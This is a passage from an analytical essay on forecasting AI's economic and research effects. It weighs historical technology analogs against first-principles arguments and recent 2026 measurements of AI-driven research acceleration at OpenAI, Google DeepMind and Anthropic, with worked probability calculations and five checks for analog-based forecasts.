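| Direct evidence suggests | Chance that AI belongs in the class | Analogs' weight | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
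| 4 points | 88 percent | 18 percent | 3.5 points |
| 11 points | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10.9 points |

A modest disagreement with the direct evidence hardly affects the analogs' weight, but a large one nearly eliminates it. The direct evidence deserves the same doubt, since the model behind it could also be badly wrong. A forecaster who allowed for either being wrong would get two groups of likely answers, one near 1 point and one near 11, and should publish both.

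This calculation assumes that AI either belongs in the class or doesn't. A reader of Muehlhauser's post described research by Monteith and colleagues (2011) on why the textbook Bayesian method for averaging models often did worse than cruder methods. The textbook method assumes that exactly one model is correct, though it allows for uncertainty about which. When the researchers extended it to include mixtures of models, it did better than the cruder methods in their tests. AI's effect on the economy could well be a mixture, with research speeding up as in a model of self-improvement while hospitals and factories change at the pace of the 1920s. However, a forecaster of AI has to assume a particular mixture, whereas Monteith and colleagues could learn the right one from data.

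### What spreads and what AI can do

The analogs deserve more weight in forecasts of AI adoption than in forecasts of what AI can automate. Adoption depends on budgets, managers, regulators and workers' habits, which are much the same for firms adopting AI as they were for firms that adopted computers. What AI can automate depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and factory records from 1910 contain no information about those.

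Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, similarly distinguishes two ways of predicting AI's abilities. One is to extrapolate from what AI can already do. The other is to reason from first principles, such as from the brain's computing power or the amount of training data available. Erdil thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but that first principles are much better for tasks it can't do yet. Because he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't do yet, he thinks people who only extrapolate will badly underestimate that value.

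Erdil's evidence is a series of failed extrapolations. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over. They wrote that a computer's abilities depend on a programmer's ability to specify what to do in each contingency. Within a decade this was no longer true, because of systems that learn from data. Economists then began to describe AI as a "prediction machine", which suited the systems of 2012 to 2019 but not the ones that write text and code. A 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng set out what AI could and couldn't do at the time, and Erdil points out that programming, mathematics and image generation don't appear in its table.

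Erdil has the same complaint about Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. He thinks the estimate is reasonable for a technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better" (large language models, the systems behind chatbots), but he doesn't expect AI to be only that in ten years.

Erdil's own first-principles estimate starts with the brain, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A person has lived for about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30, so about 10²⁴ calculations should be enough to train a system that can do what a person does, given a good enough learning algorithm. AI developers passed that amount of computing around 2023. What they lacked was the algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ calculations, a limit that comes from physics, and Erdil put the computing that people had already spent at between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. If the amount needed is equally likely to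 fall at any power of ten in the remaining range, and total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, then:

chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 = 3 ÷ (45 − 30) = 20 percent

Erdil halved this to 10 percent to allow for errors in the model, then argued that the true figure was significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The method is clear, but its result depends mainly on the assumed upper limit on how many calculations the search needs. If that limit were 10³⁶, the same formula would give 3 ÷ 6, or 50 percent. Setting the limit nine powers of ten too high distorts this estimate as much as a badly chosen reference class distorts a forecast from analogs.

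### The record of arguments from mechanism

People who rely on history reply that arguments from mechanism have often failed too. Frey and Osborne's claim is an example. Erdil counts it as extrapolation, but it was also a causal argument about how software works, and a persuasive one in 2013.

Comparisons with animal brains have also had problems. Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that AI had roughly matched the intelligence of an insect in the 1970s, when computers reached the power of an insect's brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children*, thought that both had happened only recently. Decades later, some people said the same of the AI systems of their own day and concluded that human-level AI would arrive once computers matched the human brain. These comparisons are a weak basis for predicting a date because they have placed the same milestone in several decades.

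Muehlhauser's best example of a successful argument from mechanism is the speed of single processors, which had doubled regularly for decades. An outside view would have extended the trend. But engineers knew that smaller transistors leak current and produce heat that is hard to remove, and the trend did break in 2004.

A reader asked whether anyone had predicted the slowdown in processor speeds, and a researcher working with Muehlhauser looked into it. The chip industry's own planning reports had warned of a "Red Brick Wall" of problems with no known solution, expected around 2003 to 2005. But the researcher found only people who had said that progress might stop, and nobody who had said that it would. Reports from 2001 to 2005 still listed processor speeds that proved far too high, though the industry described these as targets. Even engineers who understood the mechanism well and got the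 timing of the problems about right kept extending the trend.

Some predictions from first principles have done better. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's Law and predicted human-level AI for 2029. In 2012, Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come in 20 years and extrapolated that human-level AI was a century or more away. Kurzweil's date is still three years away, but AI's progress since 2022 has made it look much more plausible than Hanson's. In March 2025, Erdil argued that scientific reasoning would be easier to automate than many people thought, because evolution had not given humans especially efficient ways of doing it. AI's results in mathematics since then fit that prediction well.

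Neither approach has earned trust on every question. A reasonable division for AI looks like this:

| Question | Best evidence | Weight for the analogs |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will hospitals or factories reorganize around AI? | Past adoption, then current adoption figures | High |
| How much will AI add to productivity growth over ten years? | Hours of use and the gain per hour, checked against past technologies | Moderate, and falling as data arrive |
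| How well will AI do next year on tasks it already does in part? | The trend in its own results | Low |
| Which tasks will AI learn that it can't do now? | First principles, with wide error margins | Close to zero |
| Is AI speeding up AI research? | Measurements inside AI companies | Close to zero once the measurements are good |

### Evidence from inside the AI companies

The last question matters most for takeoff. Until recently, forecasters could answer it only with analogs and theory, but several companies have now published measurements.

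OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) examines how much AI agents speed up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

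The speed-up from a given success rate depends on how much of a researcher's time the tasks take. Suppose tasks like these take up half of that time and agents do 46 percent of them without using any human time. The researcher's work then takes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.54, or 77 percent, of the time it took before, which makes research about 1.3 times as fast. Time spent checking the agents' work would reduce this speed-up. OpenAI warned in its September report, also called *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), that bottlenecks would probably make overall progress lag behind such measures. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

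Figures on code have the same weakness. Thomas Kwa, of the research organization METR, argues that a large increase in the code a company writes may not speed up its research by as much, though some of his colleagues disagree. If half of research is work other than coding, and every project needs the two in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the pace. A company whose code output far more than doubles is probably using the extra code to test more ideas, without finding proportionally more good ones.

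Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. AI had automated some parts of the work, but Decrypt reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

A few weeks later, however, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) traces the remarks to an interview with the Financial Times. The term covered any use of AI to help people design, train or debug the next system, so both statements could be true. AI can contribute a great deal to each new model without speeding up their improvement,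 for instance if each improvement has become harder to find. A forecaster should give the October finding more weight because, unlike the interview, it answers the question about speed.

The strongest evidence of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on unusually broad access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

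However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the analysis and have to rely on METR's judgment.

### What this does to the weights

The precision formula also works for a speed-up if the forecaster uses logarithms. Suppose the estimate from older technologies is no speed-up in AI research, with a standard deviation of a factor of 2. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is a 95 percent interval, the analogs get about 9 percent of the weight, and the combined estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the earlier rate.

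That small weight applies to one company. For AI research in general, Google DeepMind's finding is a second case, and it suggests a factor close to 1. The two findings differ by much more than METR's stated error. If the forecaster accounts for this difference by widening the direct evidence's standard error from a factor of about 1.2 to about 1.65, the analogs' weight rises to about a third. Two companies are also a very small sample, and they may have measured different things.

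More data may not shrink the error either. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Direct evidence could therefore become less precise when it matters most.

We also can't tell from a current speed-up whether research will keep accelerating. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That follows if each gain in research speed leads to another at least as large. But if later gains become harder to find, research could stay at twice its old pace for years.

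People who have studied the same developments closely still disagree about what comes next. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil does not defend forecasts based on electricity or steam, so a forecaster can set history aside and still expect a long wait. The debate over takeoff has largely moved to bottlenecks, computing power and the difficulty of further progress, and the usual analogs help little with these questions.

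### Splitting the question

The analogs can still help with forecasting what happens after AI becomes more capable. Many questions about AI involve both capability and adoption, and a forecaster can use different evidence for each.

Take the question of whether US output per hour will grow by more than 5 percent in any year before 2037. Suppose direct evidence gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2032. If it can, past technologies suggest a 20 percent chance that firms will reorganize quickly enough for such growth. If it can't, the chance is 1 percent. These figures are invented, but the calculation is general:

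0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 10.5 percent

If new evidence raises the chance of capable AI to 80 percent, the forecast rises to about 16 percent. The 20 percent from past technologies stays the same because the forecaster has learned nothing new about how firms reorganize. A single weighted average would have reduced the analogs' weight in both parts of the forecast.

The two parts are not fully separate, because highly capable AI could help firms reorganize, for example by rewriting their old software. Dynamos could not help factories reorganize in this way. A forecaster who expects AI to do this should raise the 20 percent figure and explain why.

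### Five checks

Anyone can test a forecast from analogs without special data. Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will add 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth, the average of three cases: electricity in Europe (1.3 points), computing in the United States (0.8) and electricity in Britain (0.25, on a slightly different measure).

1. Drop each case in turn. The average then ranges from 0.5 points without Europe to 1.05 without Britain. The forecast of a gain survives, but its size depends heavily on which cases are in the list.
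2. Swap in a rival case. Replacing American computing with European computing, which came with a slowdown of perhaps 0.5 points, lowers the average to 0.35. If the forecaster can't explain why the American case is the better one, the forecast should cover both.
3. Change the start date. Counting a thirty-year delay from ChatGPT's release instead of from the 1990s would push the gains well past the next decade.
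4. Widen the interval for dependence. Treating the cases as independent gives a 95 percent interval of −1.8 to 3.4 points. But two of the three are the same technology in neighboring economies. If the correlation between cases is 0.5 and AI doesn't share what connects them, the interval becomes −3.3 to 4.9.
5. Ask what observation would lower the analogs' weight, and write it down in advance. For this forecast, it could be a survey showing that ordinary firms now reorganize around AI within two or three years, or independent measurements of research running at three times its old speed at several AI companies.

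The fifth check also applies to direct evidence. If agents are completing nearly all of OpenAI's research tasks by the end of 2027 but new models are improving no faster than before, something other than those tasks is limiting progress. That would closely resemble the factories that bought electric motors but kept their old shafts, and the analogs would deserve more weight.
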